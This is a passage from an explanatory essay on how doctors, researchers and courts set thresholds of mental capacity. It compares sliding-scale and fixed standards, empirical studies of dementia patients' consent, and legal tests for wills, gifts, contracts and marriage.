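The variable threshold reduces false negatives from 20 to 12, as Kim and Berens would predict. But it doubles them among patients making high-risk decisions, the patients critics such as Wicclair worry about. Whether that is a good trade depends on the weight given to each mistake. If A is always 10, and H is 2.5 for a low-risk decision and 40 for a high-risk one, the total weight of the mistakes is 400 under the fixed threshold and 240 under the variable one. If A instead equals H in every case, as Pugh's objection suggests it might, the total is still 400 under the fixed threshold but 450 under the variable one. Counting mistakes therefore can't settle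 the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how bad each mistake is.

The comparison also assumes that doctors apply the threshold to everyone. In practice they presume capacity and rarely examine a patient who is choosing between two painkillers, so a fixed threshold would wrongly disqualify far fewer people in low-risk decisions than the diagram implies. Defenders of a fixed threshold could also set it below the midpoint, but doctors would then accept more refusals from confused patients.

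Kim and Berens also claim that a variable threshold is the best way to find out who has capacity. Many clinicians already use one. Fogal and Schwan cite an experiment in which the risks and benefits of a patient's situation clearly influenced experienced assessors, and they note that guidelines from American legal, psychological and psychiatric associations endorse the practice. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a 2026 guide for investigators, also allows a higher standard for riskier decisions.

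*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in general hospitals, describes a woman with anorexia who had trouble swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. She may have had other help in the meantime, but if the revised risk made the difference, her right to choose her meals depended on how likely she was to choke on them.

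### Better evidence in place of a higher bar

Moving the threshold can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Pugh therefore proposes to keep it fixed and require better evidence as the stakes rise, in the hope of reducing both. Joe would have to show the same ability whichever answer he gave, but if he refused, his doctors would check more carefully whether he had it.

Pugh illustrates this with a case adapted from the code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act. Elliot recently agreed to move into a care home, after a long discussion and on his daughter's recommendation. Then he breaks his leg and tells the hospital staff he doesn't want to go back to the home. The nurses think he seems depressed and confused and doesn't understand the danger of living alone.

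They could ask a specialist in old-age psychiatry to see him. The specialist might find that he isn't depressed after all, which would prevent a false negative. They could also ask his daughter what he has said about care homes over the years. If his present wishes contradict everything he told her, the staff would know to discuss them with him further, which might prevent a false positive. Psychological tests could show how well he uses the information he is given.

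Shipsides and colleagues distinguish a *risk-evidence* scale from a *risk-investment* scale. When the stakes are high, the first requires more convincing proof, while the second requires the assessor to put in more time, money and expert advice. Pugh's proposal is close to the second. If doctors instead demanded stronger proof that Joe had capacity, they would in effect raise the threshold for *p*, and more patients who have capacity would fail the test.

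Judges in England and Wales cannot vary the standard of proof in this way. The Mental Capacity Act requires them to decide on the balance of probabilities whether someone lacks capacity, a threshold of 0.5 whatever the stakes. The Law Commission had assumed in 1993 that graver consequences would require stronger proof. But in 2008 Lady Hale ruled, in a case about taking a child from its parents, that the seriousness of the consequences makes no difference to the standard. Shipsides and colleagues think much of her reasoning applies to capacity too. A judge worried about Joe can still ask for another expert report.

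### When deeper assessment is worth it

Doctors can't give every patient the most thorough assessment. It uses staff time that other patients need and means more appointments for the patient. Pugh adds that people may not want their minds examined, may find it distressing, and may come to trust their own judgment less. *Capacity Reconceptualized* (2024) goes further and proposes that doctors treat any challenge to a patient's capacity as a medical intervention with its own risks and side effects. They would first weigh its drawbacks and benefits, and would try to avoid it where the result is unlikely to change the treatment. That would often rule out a deep assessment of Joe if he accepted the operation.

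The earlier arithmetic supports Pugh here. Suppose that *p* is 0.6 and that H and A are both 40. The doctors do best to honour Joe's refusal, with an expected loss of 16. A further assessment that showed for certain whether he had capacity would remove that loss, so it would be worth up to 16. If H and A were both 2.5, it would be worth at most 1. If the time and distress of the assessment counted as a loss of 3, it would make sense only in the first case. Real assessments are less accurate and so worth less, but the pattern is the same. The threshold depends on the ratio of H to A, while the effort worth spending on assessment depends on their size, so Douglas and Pugh can both be right.

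Pugh's view is harder to apply when no better evidence is available. Joe's cancer can probably wait a week for a second opinion, but Miss T's doctors had to act within hours. Some doubt remains even after the most thorough assessment, and doctors then have to decide how much doubt to accept. A fixed threshold of ability doesn't settle that, so they must again compare how bad each mistake would be.

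One might also doubt that longer assessments are more accurate, since nobody can check them. Pugh replies that if thoroughness didn't help, there would be no point in assessing anyone instead of guessing. This is a good reason to think some assessment is better than none, but a third interview may make the assessors more confident without making them more accurate, especially if they share a bias. For example, the Maudsley experts suspected that they were lenient towards patients who agreed to treatment, and more opinions might not correct this if the other assessors were lenient in the same way.

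### Exams and infections

Douglas's and Pugh's arguments both work only if the true standard differs from the test. Wilks denied that it does, arguing that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard for the grade.

Pugh answers that the teacher first needs some idea of what it means to have learned the material. If she then sets an exam that is too easy, some students will pass without having learned it. Those students are false positives, and the exam is a bad one.

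He supports this with an imaginary pandemic. People pass on a virus only if they have a viral load of at least 100, but the only test available detects any load above 50. If the authorities quarantine everyone who tests positive, they will confine some people who couldn't infect anybody, and they may decide that the benefits don't justify this. Then the virus mutates, and people become infectious at 50. The same people still test positive, but the authorities no longer confine anyone by mistake, so the case for using the test is much stronger. Wilks can't easily explain the improvement, because if everyone the authorities treat as infectious *is* infectious in practice, the mutation has changed nothing.

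The reply shows that the distinction makes sense and explains why a doctor who honours Joe's choice on weak evidence might still be making a mistake. It helps less with identifying the true standard. No observation would show how much understanding makes a refusal autonomous, in the way that scientists can find out who passes on a virus. Hawkins (2023) thinks philosophers should first ask what assessors of capacity are trying to determine. Until they agree, an assessor can apply Pugh's fixed threshold only by adopting a disputed theory of autonomy or a convention.

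### Doing without capacity

Fogal and Schwan would abandon the yes-or-no concept of capacity. They describe two patients, Hansel and Gretel, both 40, with a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Antibiotics have cured each of them of sepsis from an infected big toe, but doctors want to amputate the toe to be sure of removing the infection. Both patients refuse, partly because their paranoia makes them distrust the doctors and partly because they dislike the idea of losing a toe. Their abilities are identical and their decisions are equally complex. But Hansel also has diabetes and a lung disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's would be treatable.

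Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. A fixed threshold can't support both conclusions, because the two patients would either both pass or both fail. A sliding scale can, but Fogal and Schwan find three problems with how it does so.

The first is that capacity is supposed to show whether a decision is autonomous, and Hansel's weak lungs don't make his decision any less autonomous than Gretel's. High stakes can occasionally affect autonomy, but only by disturbing a person's thinking, as they do for an imaginary poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bet is large. Hansel's thinking is no more disturbed than Gretel's.

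The sliding scale also hides paternalism. If doctors respect Gretel's refusal because it is autonomous, then they are overruling an equally autonomous refusal when they operate on Hansel. They avoid admitting this by recording that he lacks capacity. If his decision isn't autonomous enough to deserve respect, then neither is Gretel's, and they have no reason to leave her with an infected toe.

Finally, they repeat Wicclair's charge of circularity, arguing that an assessor who has already weighed a patient's abilities against the danger can't cite the resulting finding of capacity as a reason to let the patient decide.

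Fogal and Schwan want to replace the capacity finding with a graded, validated measure of how autonomous a decision is. They have not yet developed this measure. Doctors would openly weigh the result against the patient's welfare and values, the harms of treatment, and fairness. They would write in Hansel's notes that his refusal deserved some respect, but not enough to outweigh the danger to his life.

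Appel (2026), in *Irrational People Have Rights Too*, builds on this challenge but wants to change what assessors look for. He objects that the law demands rational thinking of patients but not of people making other major social and economic decisions. Some patients have firm, long-standing preferences about their care but can't explain them to a doctor's satisfaction. Appel would judge a choice by the patient's values if others know them, and otherwise by whether her preferences are consistent. This would help an inarticulate patient who has always hated hospitals. But a delusion can also be consistent for decades, so assessors would still need a way to distinguish it from a long-standing preference.

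Douglas's test is one answer to Fogal and Schwan. Even if doctors knew that Hansel and Gretel were equally able, they could still be unsure whether that much ability was enough. If they were 60% confident that it was, they could honour Gretel's refusal because a mistake would be treatable, and overrule Hansel's because a mistake would probably be fatal. They wouldn't have to pretend that he was less autonomous than her. But this answer fails if the doctors are sure that Hansel meets the true standard. Overruling him is then paternalism, and Fogal and Schwan are right that the doctors should call it that.

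The better reply is that a yes-or-no finding gives patients whom doctors would like to overrule something definite to contest. Mr C, whose illness and infected leg made his case much like Hansel's, won his injunction because once the judge found that he had capacity, nobody could weigh his survival against his wishes. If the two could have been weighed, the hospital could have agreed that his refusal was fairly autonomous and still argued that his life mattered more. In separate work, Schwan himself finds some truth in the usual account of why capacity matters, though he calls it an inappropriate gatekeeper for autonomy.

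Fogal and Schwan partly anticipate this. They allow that a patient's decision might stand, however dangerous, if the patient's autonomy is above some level, and that most adults should be able to reach that level. But this restores a threshold, and they don't say whether a man with Mr C's delusions would be above it.

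## Alzheimer's patients asked to choose a proxy, a drug trial or brain surgery

The writers who invented Joe, Hansel and Gretel could set their abilities and risks to suit the argument. In 2011 Scott Kim and colleagues published a study of 188 people with Alzheimer's disease. Kim later defended the variable threshold with Berens. Each participant faced three decisions of increasing risk: appointing a research proxy, who would decide whether they took part in research; joining a hypothetical trial of a new dementia drug; and joining a hypothetical trial that involved brain surgery.

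### Three decisions, five judges

The researchers used an established capacity interview for the trials and designed a new one for choosing a proxy, according to MDedge's *Have the conversation early*. Five experienced psychiatrists independently watched recordings of the 555 interviews and judged whether each person had capacity for each decision. The researchers used the majority view as the result.

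They found that 75 of 181 people could consent to the drug trial. They judged 157 people incapable of consenting to the surgical trial, which left about 30 who could. Of the 106 people who could not consent to the drug trial, 40 could still appoint a proxy, as could 86 of the 157 who could not consent to the surgical trial. The proxy figure in the table is an estimate that assumes anyone able to consent to a trial could also choose a proxy.

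| Decision | Found capable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a research proxy | About 115 | About 60% |
| Joining the drug trial | 75 | 41% |
| Joining the surgical trial | About 30 | About 16% |

If a doctor wrote "lacks capacity" in a patient's notes after the surgical interview without specifying which decision the note referred to, the doctor would in most cases be denying her a decision she was able to make.

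The psychiatrists often disagreed. Kim reports in *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity* that all five agreed on only 81 of the 181 people considering the drug trial. They split four to one over 59 and three to two over 41, so replacing one psychiatrist could have changed the result for nearly a quarter of the group. They agreed more often about incapacity, with unanimous judgments for 56 of the 106 people they found incapable but only 25 of the 75 they found capable.

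Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the two interviewers at the Maudsley. Some judges were stricter than others, and the judges were only moderately consistent when they judged the same person twice. Consent to research was also a fairly new kind of decision for them to judge. The patients were probably harder to judge as well, because people with mild to moderate dementia can often hold a conversation and cooperate with an interviewer while missing much of what is said.

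Research centres may differ even more in how they judge capacity. Kim cites a 2002 survey in which 30 Alzheimer's centres estimated how many of their own research subjects had capacity. The estimates ranged from none to all. The centres may have recruited different kinds of patient, but that can hardly explain the whole range.

### Risk or complexity?

The three decisions differ in difficulty as well as risk, so a sliding scale may not be the only explanation for the results. Kim describes a possible first study of gene transfer for Alzheimer's. A volunteer would have to understand that surgeons would put genetic material into her brain, that the surgery carries a 1 to 4% chance of bleeding, and that nobody knows how likely the treatment is to cause tumours, cause inflammation or worsen her symptoms. The surgery is more dangerous than taking a new pill and also harder to understand, so fewer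 people would have capacity to consent to it even if the psychiatrists held everyone to the same standard.

Risk explains the proxy result least well. A proxy might later enrol the patient in the surgical trial, so appointing one could expose her to the same danger as consenting herself. It is safer only because the proxy can think about the risks for her. A more likely reason that so many people could appoint a proxy is that the decision is easier. A woman who has been married for fifty years doesn't need to understand a trial to know whether she trusts her husband. The researchers also used a different interview for this decision, which may account for some of the gap.

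*Variable Judgments of Decisional Capacity in Cognitively Impaired Research Subjects*, an American study, has the same difficulty. Research assistants asked 149 people with dementia whether they would join five hypothetical projects, then judged whether each person was able to make each decision. For most patients, the verdict varied by project. The patients' caregivers, interviewed separately, also gave verdicts that varied by project. But the projects differed in their benefits as well as their risks, and the assistants had heard each patient's answer before judging the patient's ability to decide. An assistant who thought a project was a bad idea may have judged a patient who wanted to join it more strictly.

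People with impaired abilities may still respond to risk much as others do. In a small study published in 2002, Kim and his colleagues asked 34 people with Alzheimer's and 14 healthy people which kinds of research they would join.

| Willing to take part | Alzheimer's | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Giving blood | 85% | 100% |
| Drug trial | 65% | 100% |
| Brain-scanning study | 53% | 57% |
| Brain surgery | 21% | 21% |

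Only the difference over the drug trial was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed others. The answers suggest that a high threshold for risky research will disqualify some people who would have chosen much as a healthy person would, though the answers don't show that the patients could have explained their choices.

### The same interview with a different risk

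To isolate the effect of risk, Kim, Caine, Swan and Appelbaum ran a 2006 experiment in which clinicians judged recorded capacity interviews and only the stated risk varied. Because the patient's answers stayed the same, any change in the verdicts could not be due to the patient doing worse.

Kim reports how 52 psychiatrists judged a recording of a man with Alzheimer's who was considering joining a drug trial. Nine thought he was definitely capable of making the decision, 22 probably capable, 16 probably not and five definitely not. The researchers had chosen him as a borderline case, though such cases are not rare. With opinion split about 60% to 40%, his right to decide would have depended heavily on which psychiatrist he saw.

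According to *Difficult Capacity Cases*, the experiment found that clinicians favour taking risk into account but vary considerably. Even a large and consistent effect would not show which version of the sliding scale they follow. A psychiatrist who judges the man incapable only when the trial is dangerous may think that the danger means he needs more ability, as the substantive view holds, or that it calls for stronger evidence of the same ability than his answers provide, as the epistemic view holds.

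The wording of the answers could help separate the two. On the epistemic view, a psychiatrist who thinks the man is "probably capable" should still think so when the risk rises, although she may no longer let him enrol. If she switches to "probably not capable", she has either raised the standard or answered a question about his ability as if it were about whether he should take part.

### How assessors describe their practice

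For *Difficult Capacity Cases*, researchers interviewed 26 senior psychiatrists who advise other hospital departments in England, Scotland and New Zealand about 73 cases they had found hard to judge. Several said they required more ability for a riskier decision, and talked of "setting the bar". Others said they required more evidence. Some were uneasy about the sliding scale because they felt it made a patient with cognitive impairment prove her capacity, when the law expects the assessor to prove that she lacks it.

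They broadly agreed that when the risk is higher, they must assess the patient more thoroughly and do more to support her. Pugh's proposal is therefore closer to what they agreed on than either a higher standard or a demand for stronger proof. But these were experienced specialists describing their own work, and doctors don't always do what they say. The study cites a survey in which physicians' general opinions about risk differed from their judgments of particular cases, and their personal values affected how they used the sliding scale. One of the psychiatrists interviewed admitted having a much lower threshold for finding capacity than many colleagues, and attributed this to valuing autonomy more.

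McWilliams, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, interviewed a wider group of 44 professionals in England and Wales, including social workers, psychologists, lawyers and doctors. Many approved of the presumption of capacity but found it hard to apply, because they only assessed people whose capacity they already doubted. Some made a brief assessment before calling in an expert, a practical way to reserve the most effort for the hardest cases. Others liked the idea of team assessments but thought they would not work when time was short. The stakes are often highest in emergencies, so the thorough assessment that everyone recommends for risky decisions may be least available for some of the riskiest.

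### Patients who agree with the staff

For *Going home?*, Poole, Bond and colleagues (2014) followed 29 patients with dementia or cognitive impairment on three hospital wards in north-east England. Someone had questioned where each patient should live after leaving hospital. The researchers observed ward rounds and meetings, read the patients' notes, and interviewed patients, relatives and staff.

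Staff were supposed to judge whether the patient could understand and weigh the risks of going home, but the researchers found that worry about what would happen to her tended to drive the assessment. Staff were likely to find that she lacked capacity if she disagreed with the team, and tended not to assess her if she agreed. A trainee in geriatric medicine said "we only assess their capacity if they don't" agree with the team. Grisso and Appelbaum had noticed the same habit among clinicians treating psychiatric inpatients.

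| Staff's verdict | Went home | Went to a care home | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had capacity | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Lacked capacity | 1 | 14 | 1 |

The table doesn't prove that staff judged capacity to fit where the patient would be sent, because patients who can't decide where to live may also be less able to look after themselves. The case of Mr Collier, a 74-year-old who lived alone in a squalid home, is stronger evidence. He turned down carers and kept putting off a move to sheltered housing. His average score on the Mini-Mental State Examination was 28 out of 30, which was the highest of any patient in the study and gives no sign of severe impairment. Staff took his resistance to their advice as a lack of insight, found that he lacked capacity, and sent him to a care home on the other side of the city. Three months later he said he felt he had been tricked.

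His social worker argued that he put up a good façade, made things up and could not understand what was safe. The psychiatrists in *Difficult Capacity Cases* described patients like this, often with brain damage from alcohol, who talk convincingly about their plans but can't carry them out. A short interview tends to miss the problem, so they gathered evidence of how the patient managed, then asked him about the difference between what he said and what he did. Such evidence could have justified the finding against Mr Collier, but his refusal of help could not, because an able man may prefer his own house, even a dirty one, to an institution.

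Staff could also change their verdict on capacity when they learned more about a patient's home. They first heard that Mrs Friar's home was "like a circus", and a junior doctor described her as "not all there". After a home visit, they spoke quite differently of her and her husband. They decided that she had capacity, and she went home.

A surrogate's consent is much less safe to assume for a move to a care home than for an appendicitis operation. Den Hartogh's point that a surrogate would consent anyway therefore gives staff less excuse for not assessing patients who agree to move. If staff found that a patient lacked capacity, they would have to ask what was in her best interests, and the answer might be to send her home with more support. If she had no family or friends to consult, she might also get an independent advocate. If nobody assesses a placid patient, she may move into a care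 home without anyone having considered these things.

Staff usually prefer the safer option, so it is hard to tell whether they are concerned about risk or just want to get their way. These motives are easier to distinguish when staff would rather a patient left. One psychiatrist in *Difficult Capacity Cases* described angry patients, probably impaired by drugs or withdrawal, whom ward teams allowed to discharge themselves without asking for a psychiatrist's opinion. Leaving hospital in that state can be dangerous, so both the substantive and the epistemic view would have called for a careful assessment.

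Practice therefore doesn't follow either view consistently. Which patients staff assess depends largely on the outcome staff prefer, and on the wards that Poole and colleagues observed, that preference often influenced the verdict too. Experienced assessors look more carefully when the risk is higher, and some also require more ability. One nurse on the wards suggested routinely assessing every patient. That would catch the placid patients, but it would take a lot of time and put many able people through an examination they don't need.

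### Guidance for research with older adults

Researchers have more time than hospital staff to plan whom they will assess. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, the 2026 guide for investigators working under American research rules, recommends assessing everyone if the whole group has dementia, and otherwise only people who show signs of cognitive impairment. The guide accepts the sliding scale, so a person may have capacity to give a single interview about her day centre but not to join a trial of an unproven Alzheimer's drug. Researchers should therefore always name the decision when they write that someone "lacks capacity".

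To address the disagreements that Kim found among his judges, the guide also advises researchers to decide in advance which facts a volunteer needs to understand and which questions to ask everyone. They can use the MacCAT-CR, which takes about 15 minutes and requires a trained interviewer, or a shorter conversation with set questions. They may ask relatives and doctors how well the person follows a conversation, but should not let them decide whether the person has capacity. Kim suggests that one assessor may not be enough for high-risk or invasive research.

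For people whose capacity is borderline, the guide recommends helping them decide before turning to a surrogate. A relative can take notes or help them weigh the pros and cons, and the researcher can avoid meeting them in the late afternoon, when some symptoms of dementia get worse. In one randomised trial, memory and organisation aids improved the ability of people with Alzheimer's to consent to research.

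If a volunteer still can't consent, she may be able to choose the person who decides for her, because the threshold for this is often lower. Kim's study supports letting her choose, whether the threshold is lower because the risk is lower or because the task is easier. But Kim told MDedge that people with poor access to health care may be diagnosed too late to appoint anyone. People may also find a surrogate's authority less acceptable as the risk increases. After a day of deliberation, 97% of 173 members of the American public would probably or definitely have let families consent to a drug trial for a relative with dementia, but only 68% would have let them consent to gene transfer.

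The guide requires more capacity to join a trial than to refuse one, which reverses the usual asymmetry between consent and refusal. A volunteer who lacks capacity can enrol only if a surrogate also consents. But if she keeps objecting after researchers have tried to deal with whatever is upsetting her, they should normally leave her out, even if she understands nothing about the study and her surrogate wants her to join. This is because refusing a trial seldom does a patient much harm, whereas refusing an operation may kill her. The guide allows an exception where the study offers a possible benefit that she could not get any other way, in which case honouring a confused refusal could do her real harm.

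## A will, a gift, a contract and a marriage: how legal tests differ

Kim's three research decisions became harder as they became riskier, so they could not show whether difficulty or risk raises the threshold. In non-medical cases, judges have spent more than a century developing separate tests of capacity for wills, gifts, contracts and marriages, where the harder decision is often not the riskier one. A will can be complicated without harming the person who makes it, while a marriage is easy to understand but can determine who inherits a spouse's house.

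Dennis is an invented man who tries to make a will, a gift and a contract, and to marry. He is 82, lives in England and has early Alzheimer's disease. He is a widower with a son and a daughter, a house worth £300,000 and savings of £15,000. He can follow a short explanation but tends to forget the beginning of a long one. He also believes that a neighbour who moved away years ago comes back at night to steal his milk.

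### The will

English judges still assess most wills by a test from *Banks v. Goodfellow* (Queen's Bench, 1870). John Banks, who had once been in an asylum, believed that devils and a dead man named Featherstone Alexander were pursuing him. In December 1863 he made a will in favour of his niece, Margaret Goodfellow. The same day he added up his cottage rents, about £80 a year, and offered his agent a seven-year lease at £76. He also turned down a cheque because there was no bank nearby. His doctor nevertheless thought him insane and unfit for business throughout this period.

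Margaret outlived Banks but died young, and the property was due to pass to someone not related to Banks by blood. Banks's own heir challenged the will in court. Earlier judges had written that the mind is indivisible, so a delusion on any subject made a will invalid. Chief Justice Cockburn disagreed. He thought an illness could disorder one faculty and leave the others intact, and that a delusion should defeat a will only if it had influenced the will or was likely to. Nothing suggested that Banks's delusion about devils had affected his decision about who should inherit, so the will stood.

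The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) restates the test in four parts. The person must be able to understand that he is making a will and what it will do, the extent of his property, and who has a claim on it, such as his children. Fourth, no disorder or delusion may impair his understanding or influence his feelings about the people concerned, or, in Cockburn's words, "poison his affections". Critics find this last part missing from the MacCAT-T, since a man might do well on all four abilities it measures after an illness has turned him against his daughter.

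Dennis probably passes the test for making a will, because he knows what a will is, what he owns and who his children are, and his belief about the milk thief doesn't affect who inherits. If he came to believe that his son was the thief and disinherited him for that reason, the will would probably fail.

A will can also fail because the person did not understand it, even when nobody doubts their capacity to do so. Hilborne (2026), in *Elderly client "did not understand" change solicitor made to will*, reports the case of Mark Briant, a 92-year-old with Parkinson's disease who wanted to leave half his estate to his wife. His solicitor suggested putting her half in a trust, to keep it from the local authority if she ever needed a care home. She would receive only the income from the trust, and would have to ask Briant's daughter, who would inherit whatever was left, for any of the capital.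 The judge found that Briant did not "know and approve" the contents of his will, because the solicitor had not explained the change clearly enough.

### The gift

Dennis gives his grandson £50 for his birthday, then thinks about transferring the house to his daughter, who cooks for him most evenings. The leading case on such gifts is *In re Beaney, decd* (ICLR), decided in 1977 and reported in 1978. A mother of three with advanced senile dementia had transferred her house, her only valuable asset, to one daughter. The judge held the gift void.

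He also explained how much understanding a gift requires. As Solicitors Journal's *Legal tensions* summarises the rule, judges compare the gift with everything the donor owns, and require little understanding for a small gift and more for a larger one. If someone gives away his only valuable asset, the understanding required is "as high as that required for a will", in a passage quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Same rules apply*. He must then understand what he owns and the claims of other potential recipients. Ryan-Morgan and Troup write in *Capacity to make a lifetime gift* that judges consider a series of gifts over a short period as a whole, so Dennis's daughter could not avoid the rule by having him give her his savings in £1,000 instalments.

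The judge linked the two because a gift like this leaves the will with almost nothing to distribute. Without the rule, a person who could no longer make a will could get the same result by giving everything away. But for Dennis the gift is far more dangerous than the will, because he would no longer own his home. If the required ability rose with the danger to the person deciding, the gift should require more ability than the will, but under *Re Beaney* both require the same.

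Like Miss T's refusal of blood, a gift can fail because of pressure even if the person had capacity. In *Kicks v Leigh* (Law Journals, 2014), a Mrs Smith handed over the proceeds of selling a property. The judge did not find enough evidence that she lacked capacity under the *Re Beaney* test, but set the gift aside for undue influence.

### The contract

In *Gibbons v. Wright* (High Court of Australia, 1954), two elderly women who owned property jointly with a third had signed documents so that their shares would not pass to her when they died. After their deaths, she argued that the documents had no effect because the women had lacked capacity. The High Court held that the law sets no single standard of sanity for every transaction. Each party must be able to understand the general nature of the particular transaction when someone explains it. The court also held that documents signed without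 this capacity are voidable, meaning they stand until the incapable person, or someone acting for her, chooses to cancel them, and that the surviving owner had no right to cancel them.

Dennis can therefore sell his car, since he knows that he gets the money and the buyer gets the car. A loan against his house is harder to understand. The lender would give him £60,000 now, add interest to the debt every year, and take repayment from the sale of the house after his death. He must understand that the debt will grow and that his children will inherit less, but he doesn't need to work out the compound interest. If he thinks the money is a grant for pensioners, he does not understand the general nature of the deal.

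English courts have held since *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892) that a person who lacked capacity when he made a contract can escape it only if the other party knew, or ought to have known, of his condition. American law gives him more protection. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of that law, he can cancel if mental illness left him unable to understand the transaction in a reasonable way. He can also cancel if he understood it but could not act reasonably, provided the other party had reason to know of his condition. If the terms were fair and the other party did not know of his condition, he loses the right to cancel once the deal has gone so far that undoing it would be unjust.

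So a court may find that Dennis could not make the decision and still hold him to it. This protects people who dealt with him honestly and paid for what they received. His daughter would have no such protection if he gave her the house, because she would have paid nothing for it.

### The marriage

Dennis met Jean at a lunch club, and they want to marry. In 1885 a judge described marriage as a "very simple" contract that "does not require a high degree of intelligence to comprehend". A 2021 judgment published by The National Archives quotes the remark as canonical.

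In *Sheffield City Council v E; Re E (An Alleged Patient)* (2004), a council tried to stop a 21-year-old woman from marrying a 37-year-old man with a history of sexually violent crimes. The council said she functioned like a 13-year-old. Mr Justice Munby ruled that she needed to understand the nature of marriage and the duties and responsibilities that normally go with it. She did not need to be able to evaluate this particular man, and the court had no power to consider whether marrying him was wise or in her interests.

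Later judges have added a little to the test for marriage. A ruling described in Mental Health Law Online's *Re MAB; X City Council v MB* (2006) requires assessors to consider whether the person can consent to sexual relations, which takes only a low level of understanding. *Mental Capacity Case*, a barristers' commentary from 39 Essex Chambers, notes another ruling that the person must be able to use and weigh the relevant information. Gaffney Rhys, in *Sheffield City Council v E and Another*, asks whether the duties Munby listed are legal obligations and whether an ordinary person could understand them. If most engaged couples could not explain what the law expects of spouses, a strict version of the test would disqualify them too.

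Dennis almost certainly passes, but he may not realise what the wedding will do to his will. In England and Wales, marriage cancels any earlier will, even if the person lacked the capacity to marry. Unless Dennis makes a new one, Jean will inherit most or all of what he owns, ahead of his children. The Law Commission warns that someone like Dennis may have enough capacity to marry but too little to make a new will, in which case only the Court of Protection can make one for him. Some people marry vulnerable pensioners in order to inherit this way.

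In *Park v Park*, an English case from the 1950s, an elderly man married in the morning and signed a new will later that day. A jury found that he had lacked the capacity to make the will. The Court of Appeal upheld the marriage, which had already cancelled his previous will.

### A trust amendment in California

Many Americans leave their property through a trust, which they can amend during their lifetime much as they could change a will. In *Andersen v. Hunt* (California Courts of Appeal, 2011), Wayne Andersen and his wife had set up a trust that left everything to their two children. In 2003, after his wife's death and his own stroke, he amended it to give 60% to his long-term partner, Pauline Hunt. His children challenged the amendment after he died.

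California sets a fairly low standard of capacity for making a will. Its standard for contracts and many other decisions is more demanding, and the ability required varies with the complexity of the decision. According to LexPlug's summary of *Andersen v. Hunt*, the court held that a simple trust amendment that works like a will requires only the capacity to make a will, while a complicated trust requires more. Weintraub's *Trusts & Estates Case Alert* (2014) describes *Lintz v. Lintz*, in which another California court found that a judge had wrongly applied the will standard to the trusts in the case. Under *Doolittle v. Exchange Bank* (2015), the lower standard covers an amendment that "in its content and complexity, closely resembles a will or codicil".

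The California courts call their contract standard a "sliding scale", but it rises with the complexity of the transaction, not with the gravity of the decision as Lord Donaldson's did. Andersen's amendment redirected more than half of his estate, yet the court applied the lower standard because the amendment was easy to understand. *Old Concept, New Law* (2012), a law firm's article, points out that since complexity is now a question of fact, each side can gather evidence to persuade the judge to use the standard that suits it.

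### Do the thresholds form a ladder?

Lawyers often say that marriage requires the least capacity, a will more and a contract the most. Placing wills above marriage has some judicial support. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mr Adrian Stuart Mundell v (Name 1)* describes a ruling in which Mr Justice Mostyn thought it would be "surprising" if a will needed less capacity than a marriage. The Law Commission treats it as settled that a will needs more capacity than a marriage.

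Contracts and gifts do not always require more capacity than a will. Under *Gibbons v. Wright*, a person must be able to understand the particular transaction, and selling a car is much easier to understand than borrowing against a house. Most people would also find selling a car easier to understand than making a will. Gifts vary just as widely, from birthday money to a house.

A ranking also works only if someone who can manage a harder transaction can manage every easier one. If Dennis had a delusion that his son was stealing from him, he might still negotiate the loan well, but he could not make a valid will that cut the son out because of that delusion. A young man who did not understand sexual relations might be unable to marry but able to leave his savings to his sister, which would reverse even Mostyn's order. In the MacArthur study, many patients likewise failed one test and passed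 another.

### Complexity, stakes, reversibility or harm to others

The table sets out Dennis's English transactions so that the possible explanations for the thresholds can be compared.

| Transaction | Understanding required | Can Dennis undo it? | Who is most at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 gift | Low | No | Nobody |
| Gift of the house | As high as for a will | No | Dennis, then his son |
| Will | High | Yes, while he has capacity | His children |
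| Loan against the house | Depends on the loan | Rarely | Dennis, then his children |
| Marriage | Low | By divorce | Dennis and his children |

Whether a decision can be reversed explains very little of the difference between these tests. Dennis can tear up his will tomorrow, yet making it requires far more understanding than giving away £50, which he cannot demand back. One could reply that he will lose the ability to change the will if his dementia gets worse, but by then he will probably be unable to reverse most other decisions too.

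Harm to others explains part of the test for wills. A will cannot hurt Dennis, since it has no effect until he is dead, but it can disappoint his children, so Cockburn's test requires him to be able to consider their claims. Medical law has no equivalent requirement, and nobody asked whether Mr C had considered what his death would mean to his relatives. Marrying Jean could disinherit Dennis's children as completely as a will could, but the test for marriage does not require him to think about them.

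If the stakes determined the threshold, marriage would be near the top of the table. *Re Beaney* is the best evidence that they do, because the understanding required there rises with the size of the gift. But the size of a gift also affects how much there is to understand. Dennis can give a grandson fifty pounds without considering competing claims, because everyone else's inheritance stays more or less the same, but he has to consider all of those claims if he gives away the house. Shipsides and colleagues explained the two head-injured investors in the same way. A man with no family would find it easier to understand giving away his house, even though he would also lose his home.

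Complexity therefore explains the differences best, and the California courts rely on it openly. But someone has to decide which facts a person must understand. The test for marriage is simple partly because judges don't require an understanding of the spouse's character. If Dennis also had to understand that the wedding would cancel his will and put Jean ahead of his children, marrying would be about as complicated as making a will.

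Judges probably have good reason to leave these things out. Few couples of any age could explain the law of inheritance, and a demanding test would keep many people with learning disabilities from ever marrying. Preventing an able person from marrying is a very serious wrong, so in the earlier arithmetic A is high and the threshold falls. A lower threshold also means that people like Jean can sometimes exploit people like Dennis, and the courts have mostly left that problem to the law of inheritance.

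These tests give little support to Donaldson's claim that graver decisions need greater capacity. The law requires more ability for some serious transactions than for trivial ones, but it lets people marry with very little, even though marriage is one of the most consequential decisions of their lives.

### The golden rule

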